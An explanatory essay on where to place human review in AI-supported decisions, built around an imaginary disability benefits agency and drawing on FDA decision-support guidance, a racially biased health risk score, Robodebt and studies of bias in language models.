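# Where to place human review in AI-supported decisions

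## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for an arrangement in which a person and a computer system both help to make a decision. Hospitals, banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score or summarise people's cases. When someone asks what happens if the software gets a case wrong, the usual reassurance is that a human stays in the loop. Lawmakers also rely on human involvement, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a collection of over forty government policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in official decisions. But the phrase leaves unclear when the person acts, what the person's job is, and whether the system waits for an answer.

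An imaginary public agency decides 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year, or about forty every working day. Each claim arrives as a file of forms, doctors' letters and hospital records. Much of this is health data, a type of "special category data" that gets extra protection under European and British law.

### One claim, from purchase to appeal

People make decisions that affect a claim before the claimant applies. The agency's managers buy a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and decide which parts of each file it will receive. A policy team then writes a standing instruction for the model to summarise the medical evidence, compare it with the eligibility rules, and propose an award or a refusal. Months later, a former warehouse worker with a damaged spine sends in her form. The model works through her file, picking out diagnoses and looking up rules, and generates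 a two-page summary with a proposal to refuse the claim. The agency adopts the proposal as its decision and informs her by letter. She appeals, and someone looks at the file again.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the warehouse worker's claim involves all four. "This evidence probably falls short of the threshold" is a prediction, and "refuse" is a recommendation. The refusal becomes a decision when the agency adopts it. The agency executes the decision by sending the letter and withholding the money. A person could step in between any two consecutive steps, although in a fast system they may be seconds apart.

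Along the whole sequence there are four stages at which a person can act.

| Stage | Where the claim stands | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | Managers choose the tool and the data; the policy team writes the instruction | How the system will treat every later claim |
| While the model works | The model is reading the file, looking up rules and drafting | The course of this one run |
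| After the output, before the decision takes effect | The summary and proposal exist, but no letter has gone out | The result, before the claimant feels it |
| After the decision takes effect | The claimant has her letter and may appeal | The result, once she has already lived with it |

The stages differ in how many claims a person affects and how much of each claim they see. The managers who choose the data affect all 10,000 claims without reading any. If they leave hospital letters out of the model's input, every summary that year will lack them. A caseworker who reviews a finished proposal sees one claim closely and can correct it, but the next file will have the same gap. After a decision takes effect, the case comes back to the agency only if an audit samples it or the claimant has the energy to complain.

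It is harder to picture a person intervening while the model works, because the work may last only seconds. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who changes a document-review tool's search settings partway through its search. In a benefits system, the equivalent is often a referral, in which the system sends a case to a person instead of settling it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case close to the imaginary agency's in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that case, a welfare system finds income records that conflict with the income a claimant declared. The EDPS recommends that such a system alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand over control. A designer can also build in a checkpoint, where the process halts until a person approves, changes or stops it.

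The EDPS uses three broader stages: design, real-time monitoring and audit after the decision. It considers real-time monitoring potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. This stage covers two of the four in the table, which are worth separating because the reviewer sees unfinished work in one and a polished summary that no longer shows how the model arrived at it in the other.

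### In the loop, on the loop

A human is in the loop when nothing in a case takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, the warehouse worker's refusal stays a draft until a caseworker signs it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the system sends letters while a supervisor follows them on a screen and can stop one letter or the whole run. Writers describe a human as off the loop when nobody watches or can intervene.

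Many authors use the term more loosely. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would describe as on the loop, as well as people who have no real power to change the result. The definition is deliberately broad because they want to describe what lawmakers ask for, which is often only that a person be involved.

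Disciplines also disagree about the term. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer scientists mostly mean a person who helps to develop and train a system, while regulators mean a person who influences it in operation. The European Commission defines it strictly, as "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and calls such involvement neither possible nor desirable. Züger and colleagues prefer a wide definition that covers anyone, at any point in a system's life, whose role significantly affects the quality of its decisions. They have good reason to, because the policy team that writes the agency's instruction may shape more outcomes than any caseworker. But under their definition the agency could keep its promise in the spring, before the warehouse worker had applied, and she still wouldn't know whether anyone had read her file. The narrow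 sense is more useful to a claimant, provided nobody takes it to mean that the earlier choices don't matter.

Some writers add a third label, the human in command. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, follow EU guidelines of 2019 in distinguishing this person, who holds final authority over the system, from humans in and on the loop. Their examples show how easily the labels overlap. Their human in command is a researcher who reviews a system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. Their human in the loop is a researcher who reviews a system's choice of trial participants. Both researchers check an output before anyone acts on it. Their human on the loop deals with reports of side effects that the system has flagged because it cannot handle them, which is as much referral as supervision.

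### Where the terms came from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, people's responses to a system were used to train it further.

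In engineering, the loop is an actual feedback circuit. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that one of the earliest diagrams of it may be by Thomas Sheridan and co-authors, who studied the remote control of machines. Sensors send data to a controller, which sends commands to the motors, and the motors change what the sensors detect next. A human operator is in the loop when the circuit passes through them.

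The term "on the loop" owes much to military and vehicle research. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 strategy for unmanned aircraft, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions and able to override the system immediately. The loop was a fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the planners expected machines to complete it in microseconds or less. Requiring a person to approve each cycle would slow it to human speed.

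Wilson and colleagues argue that the image of a loop fits decision systems badly, and the benefits agency supports their argument. The agency takes in information from the claimant, her doctor and a hospital, and sends a decision to the claimant, but nothing automatically returns to the model or the doctor. The closest thing to a return path is an appeal, which exists only if the claimant files one. Wilson and colleagues also note that in ordinary speech "keep me in the loop" means "keep me informed", and implies that the person won't normally have to do anything. A manager who receives a copy of every refusal is in the loop in that sense. In machine learning, the phrase also covers an employee who labelled old claims to train the model, even if she never sees a new one.

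### Two agencies with the same promise

Suppose two agencies, one in the north of a country and one in the south, buy the same model and publish the same sentence: "A human is in the loop for every claim." Both employ reviewers, people assigned to examine the system's work in a case or set of cases, and both let them override the system, that is, depart from what it proposed or did.

In the north, the reviewer reads the medical letters in the file before she looks at the model's proposal. She can ask the model which page supports a sentence in its summary, and she can send the file back for a second run. Then she writes the decision. In the south, the reviewer receives a list at four o'clock of the day's forty names, with a proposed outcome beside each and an "approve all" button. He can untick individual names.

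Both agencies meet the strict definition, since neither sends a letter until a person has acted. But suppose the model has overlooked a surgeon's letter on page 61, which records that the warehouse worker cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. The northern reviewer has read that letter, so she has a fair chance of noticing that the summary omits it, and she can override the refusal. The southern reviewer sees nothing that could reveal the mistake, so however conscientious he is, he could only untick the worker's name on a hunch.

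*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the same spread in general terms, using "human in the loop" to cover trivial monitoring, a single action at the endpoint, and involved interaction. The southern agency's button is about as minimal as an endpoint action can be. Wilson and colleagues would call the agency's published sentence "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it presents the system as favourably as possible and omits how little the person can do. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) likewise links the effectiveness of oversight to how an organisation designs it and carries it out.

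The northern arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it omits, without checking enough. A reviewer who has accepted the model's proposals all week may skim the fortieth file and rely on the summary instead of reading the letters. According to the EDPS, a system's suggestions can steer people by framing their choices, even when the final decision is formally theirs. Reading the letters first helps the reviewer form her own view to compare with the proposal, but she may not keep to that order late in the week.

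### Three questions inside one phrase

Whether a human is in the loop depends partly on which stages of a decision the loop includes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to travel up and down when called, no human is in the loop, since lifts no longer have operators. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. The same ambiguity arises at the agency. A reviewer who signs the final award or refusal is in the loop if "the decision" means only that last step. But if it also means working out what the medical evidence shows, the model's output may have largely determined the result before the reviewer sees the case. Crootof and colleagues find a similarly narrow definition in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the International Committee of the Red Cross focused on the selection and attack of targets.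 That focus leaves out people who build or train systems that only recommend targets, although their work can have lethal effects.

The agency might put a person in the loop to catch mistakes, to explain a refusal to the claimant, or to be the named official who answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine such roles and warn that some may conflict. To catch the missing surgeon's letter, a reviewer needs the original file and time to read it. To explain the refusal, she needs the reasons and a way to contact the claimant. If the agency only wants someone to hold responsible, a name on a form is enough. These three arrangements may look identical from outside.

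An output is advisory if it changes nothing until a person acts on it, and executive if it takes effect unless a person stops it. Wilson and colleagues treat this difference as a matter of design. Suppose the only reviewer is ill for a week and about two hundred claims come in. If the outputs are advisory, two hundred people wait, some of them without money for rent. If the outputs are executive, two hundred letters go out, including any for which page 61 was overlooked. Either default can do harm, so the agency has to choose one knowingly.

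The answers to these questions can vary independently, so readers learn little from the phrase "human in the loop" alone. The northern agency could publish a more useful sentence: "A caseworker who has read your medical records decides your claim before we write to you, and a claim that nobody has read will wait."

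## How does an advisory output differ from an executive one?

An output is executive if it takes effect when nobody touches the claim, and advisory if it lapses. Even an output worded as a suggestion, such as "Suggested outcome: refuse", is executive if another program turns the day's suggestions into letters at midnight.

When no one acts on an advisory output, the existing situation continues, so the arrangement favors people who already receive a benefit over people waiting for one. If the warehouse worker is applying for the first time and no one acts on the model's proposal, she gets no money. If she already has an award and the model proposes ending it at a yearly check, the same inaction keeps her payments going.

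### From a summary to a sent letter

The agency can give the model a larger or smaller role in the warehouse worker's claim. The grades below run from the smallest role to the largest.

| Grade | What the model produces | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Two pages on her medical evidence | The claim waits |
| Flag | A note that two doctors disagree about how long she can sit | The claim waits |
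| Score | 38 out of 100 for how well the evidence meets the threshold | The claim waits |
| Recommendation | "Refuse", with reasons | The claim waits |
| Pre-filled decision | A finished refusal letter with a space for a signature | The letter stays in the file |
| Decision with a veto period | The same letter, due to go out in two working days | The letter goes out |
| Decision applied at once | The same letter, sent within seconds | The letter has already gone |

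An advisory output takes effect only if a person approves it, while an executive output takes effect unless a person objects. A pre-filled decision is advisory because someone must sign the letter before it goes out. A decision with a veto period is executive, even if the letters are identical, because the letter goes out unless someone stops it.

Advisory outputs differ in how much thinking they leave to the caseworker. If the model gives her a summary, she still has to weigh the evidence and choose an outcome, although the model has selected that evidence. She only has to sign a pre-filled decision, but if she disagrees with it, she has to write a new one from scratch.

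The same output can also be advisory for one claimant and executive for another. Suppose the model flags doubtful claims for caseworkers to examine, and the agency pays the rest automatically. The model's output is advisory for the flagged claims but executive for the others, because leaving a claim unflagged releases the money without human review.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

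At the agency, acquisition means fetching the hospital records and loading them into the system. The summary, the flag and the score belong to analysis. The recommendation and the pre-filled decision belong to selection, and in the last two grades the software also carries out the decision. No grade in the table belongs to acquisition, but page 61 can be lost at that stage. If the program that loads the file drops scanned pages, the model never receives the surgeon's letter, and even an accurate summary of the remaining pages will omit it.

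Parasuraman and his co-authors based their levels of automation on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but if a claimant's caseworker is off sick, the computer's suggestion waits for approval at level five and takes effect at level six once the time to veto runs out.

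Separating the functions also makes the northern and southern agencies easier to compare. Execution is the same in both, with software sending the letters after a person approves them. Analysis differs, because the northern reviewer reads the medical letters and redoes the analysis herself, while the southern reviewer leaves it entirely to the model.

Automating the execution of a decision doesn't by itself make an output executive. If a caseworker reads a claimant's file and decides, and software then prints and posts her letter, she still controls the result. The risk to the claimant comes when software both selects the decision and carries it out, with no person in between.

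An agency can use the model's four functions to find where a person's judgement enters a decision, but it shouldn't infer from a level of automation how well its caseworkers will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, write that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting performance.

### How each kind goes wrong

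Faulty advice causes harm through what the person who receives it does or fails to do. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on programs that help clinicians decide, calls following incorrect advice an error of commission and failing to act because nothing prompted you an error of omission. If the summary wrongly states that the warehouse worker can sit all day, a caseworker may believe it and refuse the worker, but may also find the statement odd and look it up. If the summary doesn't mention sitting at all, the caseworker has no statement to doubt.

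An executive output takes effect unless someone intervenes in time, so it can do harm without persuading anyone. Suppose a system issues forty claim decisions a day, and each letter waits two working days, during which a supervisor can veto it. If he can read eight files a day, thirty-two decisions a day take effect unread. Extending the veto period to a week would give him longer to consider any one letter, but he could still read only eight a day.

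A mistake also affects more claims the longer it goes undetected. If the policy team misstates an eligibility rule and the error only comes to light through a successful appeal thirty working days later, the agency will have applied the wrong rule to 1,200 claims.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who no longer carry out a task recover badly when the automation breaks down. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a simulated control task that thirty people performed at various levels of automation. Under normal conditions, they benefited most when the software carried out the actions, but when the automation failed, not having done that part of the work themselves hampered their recovery. The agency may be in a worse position, because an operator of a control system can usually see that something has gone wrong, whereas a wrongful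 refusal looks to the agency like any other letter.

Each kind of output needs oversight suited to the way it fails. A person who might rely too heavily on advice needs to check it against the original evidence or another source that the model didn't write. Reading a summary closely can show her that it contradicts itself, but not that it omits a letter included in the original evidence. She also needs enough time to form her own view before she signs.

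Reading every file can't be the main safeguard for executive outputs, because the agency automated the decisions to avoid that work. Managers have to set limits in advance, such as letting the model grant claims by itself but never refuse one. While the system runs, someone has to read a sample of files and monitor figures that would change if something went wrong, such as the daily share of refusals. That person must be able to stop the run without waiting for a manager's approval.

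To correct the effects of a faulty instruction, the agency must also be able to trace every affected claim, pay what it owes and write to the claimants again. But back payment in June won't give someone back a flat they lost in April, so the harder an outcome is to undo, the more the agency depends on its limits and its stop button.

### How advice turns into decision

An agency can begin with advice and end up with something close to automatic decisions without changing the model at all.

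Workload is the simplest way an advisory output can become executive in practice. If a caseworker needs 45 minutes to read a file, forty files a day take thirty hours, slightly more than four people can manage in seven-hour days. If the agency is pleased with the AI summaries and cuts the team to two, each caseworker has twenty files a day and 21 minutes for each. They can't read all the files, so they read the summaries instead.

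With a target of twenty closed claims a day, officials then come to take the shortcut routinely. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time, productivity targets and pressure to standardise push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. On this account, relying on the system is reasonable for each official rather than simply careless, because questioning it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Spatola also reports experiments that link systems giving direct answers with growing reliance and later missed errors, but provides no figures.

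Defaults can also turn an advisory output into an executive one. If the screen opens with "approve" already ticked, a caseworker approves the proposal just by moving to the next file. Someone trying to clear a backlog might add a rule that adopts any proposal left untouched for ten days. Every proposal would then be executive, and the caseworkers might not hear about the change.

The agency may also require reasons only from caseworkers who override the proposal. A caseworker can agree with one click, but to override she must write half a page and find a manager to countersign it. If that takes 25 minutes, the override alone takes longer than she has for the whole claim. It also leaves a record of her disagreement for a manager to question, whereas nobody is likely to question her agreement. Asking for a short reason either way would remove much of the imbalance but slow down approvals.

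Sometimes the system narrows the caseworker's choice before they make it. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost or opportunity into an eligibility threshold. A caseworker who wonders whether a score of 38 is close enough to the pass mark has already accepted that the score measures what the rules mean by disability.

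Ji also takes up the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future and drifting into it through inertia or procedural momentum. Ullmann-Margalit was writing about big personal decisions, but the distinction also applies to organizations. An agency can drift into refusing a claim when someone signs the refusal at the end of the process without anyone ever having really chosen to refuse it.

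### Does the label still matter?

If advice can change in this way, the difference between advisory and executive outputs seems to depend on how people use them. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal division between fully automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a process that a person formally controls. On this view, the southern agency's forty proposals are executive outputs with a short delay, whatever the agency calls them. European judges and lawmakers have moved some way in this direction. In the SCHUFA case, judges asked how strongly lenders draw on a credit score, and in the AI Act, lawmakers asked whether a system materially influences a decision.

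Formal authority still matters for accountability. If the decision legally belongs to a named caseworker, the claimant knows who must give her reasons, and an appeal body knows whom to question. The caseworker can also refuse to sign as soon as she notices something wrong, without having to persuade anyone to switch the system off. If there are too few reviewers, an advisory process builds up a backlog that managers can see, whereas an executive one still appears to be running well.

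This reply is right about authority, but it justifies holding the caseworker responsible only if she could have decided otherwise. Blaming the southern reviewer for page 61 would punish him for missing a letter that nobody showed him and draw attention away from the managers who designed his screen. So an agency has good reason to keep formal authority over the decision with a person, but it should check how caseworkers actually use the files before calling its outputs advisory.

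### A regulator's working test

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has had to turn this distinction into a test that software makers can apply. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA published its updated interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is non-binding, but its four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all four to be excluded.

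Under two of the criteria, the software must not process medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat, and must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. The third requires it to support a health professional or give her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement. Software can meet this criterion by offering a ranked list of treatments, but not by giving a single specific output or directive. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against software that offers one option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

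Under the fourth criterion, the professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient and any gaps in the data.

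One program that passes this criterion lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It names the clinical guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes a contrasting program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time and training, but it fails because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it used or which variables influenced the result. She also lacks the details needed to judge whether the program's test results apply to her patients.

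This test does not depend on the type of technology. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a March 2026 town hall at which an FDA official explained that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

A clinician who has to act at once can't review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, and adds that urgency increases automation bias. In an example close to the warehouse worker's condition, the FDA doesn't enforce its device requirements for a program that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. It still oversees a program that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

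Earlier guidance also treated urgency under the third criterion. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 6 January version still contained a trace of this, which the FDA removed in the reissue. Urgency fits better under the fourth criterion, because a shortage of time prevents anyone from checking a suggestion but doesn't turn it into an instruction. The practical effect of the move is probably small. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the overall approach unchanged and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA only partly clarified this at the town hall, where it said that a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails, but other software that warns of harm within 24 hours may pass.

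A program that fails the test remains under device regulation, which can require FDA clearance or approval before sale. In effect, if the clinician can't check each output in time, a regulator may examine the product beforehand instead. The benefits agency does something similar when it sets limits in advance for executive outputs.

The FDA does not regulate disability benefits, but the benefits agency could borrow the FDA's fourth criterion. A summary that ended with "pages 1 to 60 of 64 processed" would have given the caseworker a reason to open the file at page 61. The southern reviewer's list of names and outcomes would clearly not meet the criterion.

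The criterion can't establish whether people will have the time that the software's maker expects. The FDA's examples of software that passes assume a clinician with sufficient time and training. The test applies to the product, not to the hospital that buys it, so a program can meet all four criteria and still be used in a clinic where each doctor has four minutes per patient. The FDA notes in its guidance that developers may need to test usability, but it said at the town hall that it had no specific tests to recommend.

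## What can a person settle before the model runs?

By the time the warehouse worker sends in her form, people at the agency have made at least six choices that affect her claim. Some of these choices may not have felt like decisions, because someone accepted a supplier's default setting or copied last year's template.

| Choice | What it means at the benefits agency | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
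| Whether to use a model for this question | Only summarise evidence, or also propose refusals | The head of the agency, with written legal advice |
| What the model predicts or writes | "Does the evidence meet the rule?" or "Would we have granted this last year?" | The policy team, with a doctor and experienced caseworkers |
| Which data it receives | The claim form alone, or hospital letters and scanned pages too | The records manager and the data protection officer, with caseworkers |
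| The wording of the prompt or template | The text of the eligibility rule, and what to write when evidence is missing | The policy team, with a lawyer who compares the text with the regulations |
| Thresholds | The score below which a claim goes to a caseworker | The manager who answers for wrong refusals |
| What the model may do unasked | Request a missing record, close an old claim, send a letter | The head of operations, within limits that the lawyer has approved |

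An agency shouldn't leave the supplier to decide by default where to set the threshold, what data the model uses or what it may do unasked. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a software company has no particular knowledge of how a wrong refusal affects a claimant. Caseworkers should be part of the discussion about data because they know which documents claims tend to depend on. A cautious agency might let the model request a missing hospital letter unasked, but never take a step that costs a claimant money.

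### Errors that agree with the file

Suppose a person qualifies under the regulations if she cannot sit for more than thirty minutes, but the policy team types "ten minutes" into the instruction. This time the model finds the surgeon's letter on page 61 and quotes it correctly. It then compares the twenty minutes the worker can sit with the ten-minute limit in its instruction, and proposes a refusal. A reviewer who opens page 61 will see that the quotation is accurate and the conclusion follows from the rule on her screen. Unless she knows the regulations well, nothing will prompt her to check them.

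By contrast, a model that misread one file in fifty at random would get 200 claims a year wrong, but each mistake would conflict with something in that claimant's file, so a careful reader might find it. The wrong figure affects every claimant who can sit for between ten and thirty minutes, and their refusals are all consistent with one another. After a month, a reviewer may think ten minutes is the rule. A lawyer could have prevented all those refusals by spending fifteen minutes comparing the instruction with the regulations.

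### A score for need that measured spending

A poor choice of target can be harder to recognise than a typing mistake. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examines one that had seemed sensible to a whole industry. American health systems use commercial risk scores to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools cover about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and sent the details of those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

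The score was supposed to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained the algorithm to predict the following year's medical costs. Insurers have good data on costs, but there is no single accepted measure of health.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and later medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The developers had excluded race from the data, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending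 therefore understated their need. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors reviewed most of these scores before enrolment, but their decisions changed the racial mix of those enrolled very little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have produced 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which may overstate their effect. A doctor considering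 one patient can't see that other patients with the same score are healthier.

The manufacturer had reasons for using cost as the target. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, but when they trained new algorithms on the same data, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black with total cost as the target, compared with 26.7 per cent with chronic illness as the target. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A trial version with a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess illnesses among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

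The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by training a score on past awards or on the number of medical letters in a file. A claimant who lives two bus rides from the nearest clinic will have fewer letters, so her score would be low partly because the clinic is hard to reach.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, did great damage without machine learning. Its central fault was a rule for dividing up income. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If a recipient confirmed the employer's total, or didn't explain why it differed from the income they had reported, the system spread that total evenly over the period. It then treated any apparent overpayment as a debt.

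A student might earn 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefit for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of 500 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If 500 dollars is enough to reduce her benefit, she appears to owe money for the months when she most needed it. An official who checked the calculation would find no error in it, because the employer and the total are real and the division is correct.

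The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, examined how this happened. According to its *Report* (2023), a mismatch only gave officials a reason to open a file before the scheme began. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed payment records. The new scheme covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

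Several people saw the problem before the system ran. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that the plan needed none, and did not mention averaging. In pilots that year, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to become the normal method. The department still launched the online system fully in September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilots.

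The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), it had wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people.

So lawyers identified the fault in time at the design stage, but officials could leave their advice out of the proposal. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. It also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff and the release of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Britain provides some of this openness by requiring central government departments to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance*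 (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, reports that the register of these tools listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, including one that scores risk in Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

### How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

With a language model, part of the rule is written in prose, and an ordinary-looking sentence in it can change how the model treats people. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. All the prompts warned against bias, and with simple prompts the models showed little. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 per cent appeared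 in interview rates, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones. But a benefits manager could easily add a similar line, such as "propose an award only in the strongest cases", and think of it as guidance on quality.

Instructing a model to be fair helps only somewhat. For *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They made 151,200 prompts from 70 short requests, including one for welfare, by varying the applicant's age, sex and background, the language and the instruction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both favoured women, younger people and some backgrounds, such as African-American. The best fairness instruction narrowed the gap between the most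 and least favoured groups by 27 per cent on average. When the researchers asked for a summary instead of a yes or no, they found little bias. The benefits agency therefore has a reason to ask for summaries rather than proposed outcomes, although summaries don't protect anyone against a missing page.

The wording of the case seems to matter less on average. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested eleven models on invented cases from ten fields and restated facts in equivalent terms, for example by replacing a 95 per cent survival rate with a 5 per cent death rate. The decision changed in 5.0 per cent of cases, about as often as when they altered only punctuation or a single synonym, though they call the effect a substantial bias. Investment recommendations were an exception, as restating the facts changed 20.4 per cent of them.

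Basu and Chakraborty also tested a setup in which each model only extracted the relevant facts, and a short conventional program applied fixed rules to them. Irrelevant changes then altered fewer decisions in seven of nine models, but in GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 3.7 to 6.2 per cent, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. At the benefits agency, the model would record "sitting: 20 minutes, page 61", and the program would compare the 20 minutes with thirty. A lawyer can check a line of code containing the number thirty more easily than she can predict what a model will do with a paragraph.

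Rewriting a prompt won't remove every bias. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) studied how models' decisions in moral dilemmas changed when researchers revealed a person's sex or race. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, the decision turned against that person more often than in their favour. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, models that rated applicants one at a time showed much the same age bias as models that compared two.

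Someone who checks the agency's prompt against the regulations could catch the wrong number of minutes, a missing exception, or a demand for "the strongest cases" that has no basis in law. She could also notice that the prompt has no instructions for missing records. She can't find the model's biases by reading the prompt, and the model's explanations may not reveal them either, since *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found hiring biases that never appeared in the models' reasoning.

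She has to run tests for those. She could take several hundred closed claims, change only the name or age in each, and count how many proposals change. She could then run the old and new wording of the prompt on the same claims. A second set of runs with trivial edits would show how much the model's proposals vary anyway. She needs a large sample because a shift of 3 per cent, at the lower end of those in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, would on average change fewer than one proposal in a test of twenty files. She should also vary the writing style in the claims, since claim forms contain a good deal of claimants' own prose. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of identity in a user's writing biased answers in five fields, including government benefits.

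### The data protection impact assessment

An organisation can make these checks during a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR, in both its EU and UK versions, requires one before an organisation starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so the benefits agency needs an assessment.

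The agency must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to claimants, and set out how it will deal with those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of claimants or their representatives. If a high risk would remain despite its precautions, the agency must consult the regulator before the processing begins. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

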